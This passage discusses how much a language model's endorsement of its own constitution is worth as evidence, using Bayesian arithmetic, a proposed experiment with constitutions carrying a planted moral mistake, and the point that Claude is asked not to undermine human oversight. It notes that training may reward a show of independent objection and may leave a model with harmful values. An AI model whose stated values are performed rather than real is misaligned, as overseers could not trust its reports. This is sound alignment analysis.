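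The strength of a model's endorsement as evidence for a principle depends on how likely the model would have been to endorse a bad one. Suppose training leads a model to endorse a sound principle 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. If we start out 50% confident that a principle is sound, the model's endorsement should raise our confidence only to about 51%, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51. Its objection would lower our confidence to about 33%, since 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.33. With these numbers, we learn far more from a model's rare objections than from its agreement. But if training also rewards a show of independent thought, the model may object for that reason, which would make its objections less informative too.

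The differences between the four Claude models don't establish how strongly their agreement with the constitution supports it. Mythos Preview may have endorsed the constitution more readily because it understood it better or because training had shaped it more closely to the document. A better test would be to train similar models on versions of the constitution that differ in one principle, including some versions with a serious moral mistake. If the models endorsed the mistake as readily as the original, their agreement would be no evidence that the original was right. Rejecting the mistake while accepting most of the document would show that they could judge the text with some independence.

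People's upbringing also shapes both their values and the judgement they use to assess them, and we don't usually dismiss everything they endorse. But a person normally meets parents, teachers, friends and books that disagree with one another. A developer can use one document to write a model's training examples, rank its answers and finally ask for its opinion of that document, which removes much of the disagreement that might expose a mistake.

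A model's endorsement of its values might make them more stable, as Askell and Carlsmith hope, even if it is poor evidence that the values are correct. Stability helps only if the values are good, and Askell and Carlsmith accept that training may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. They therefore ask Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when it is confident in its reasoning.
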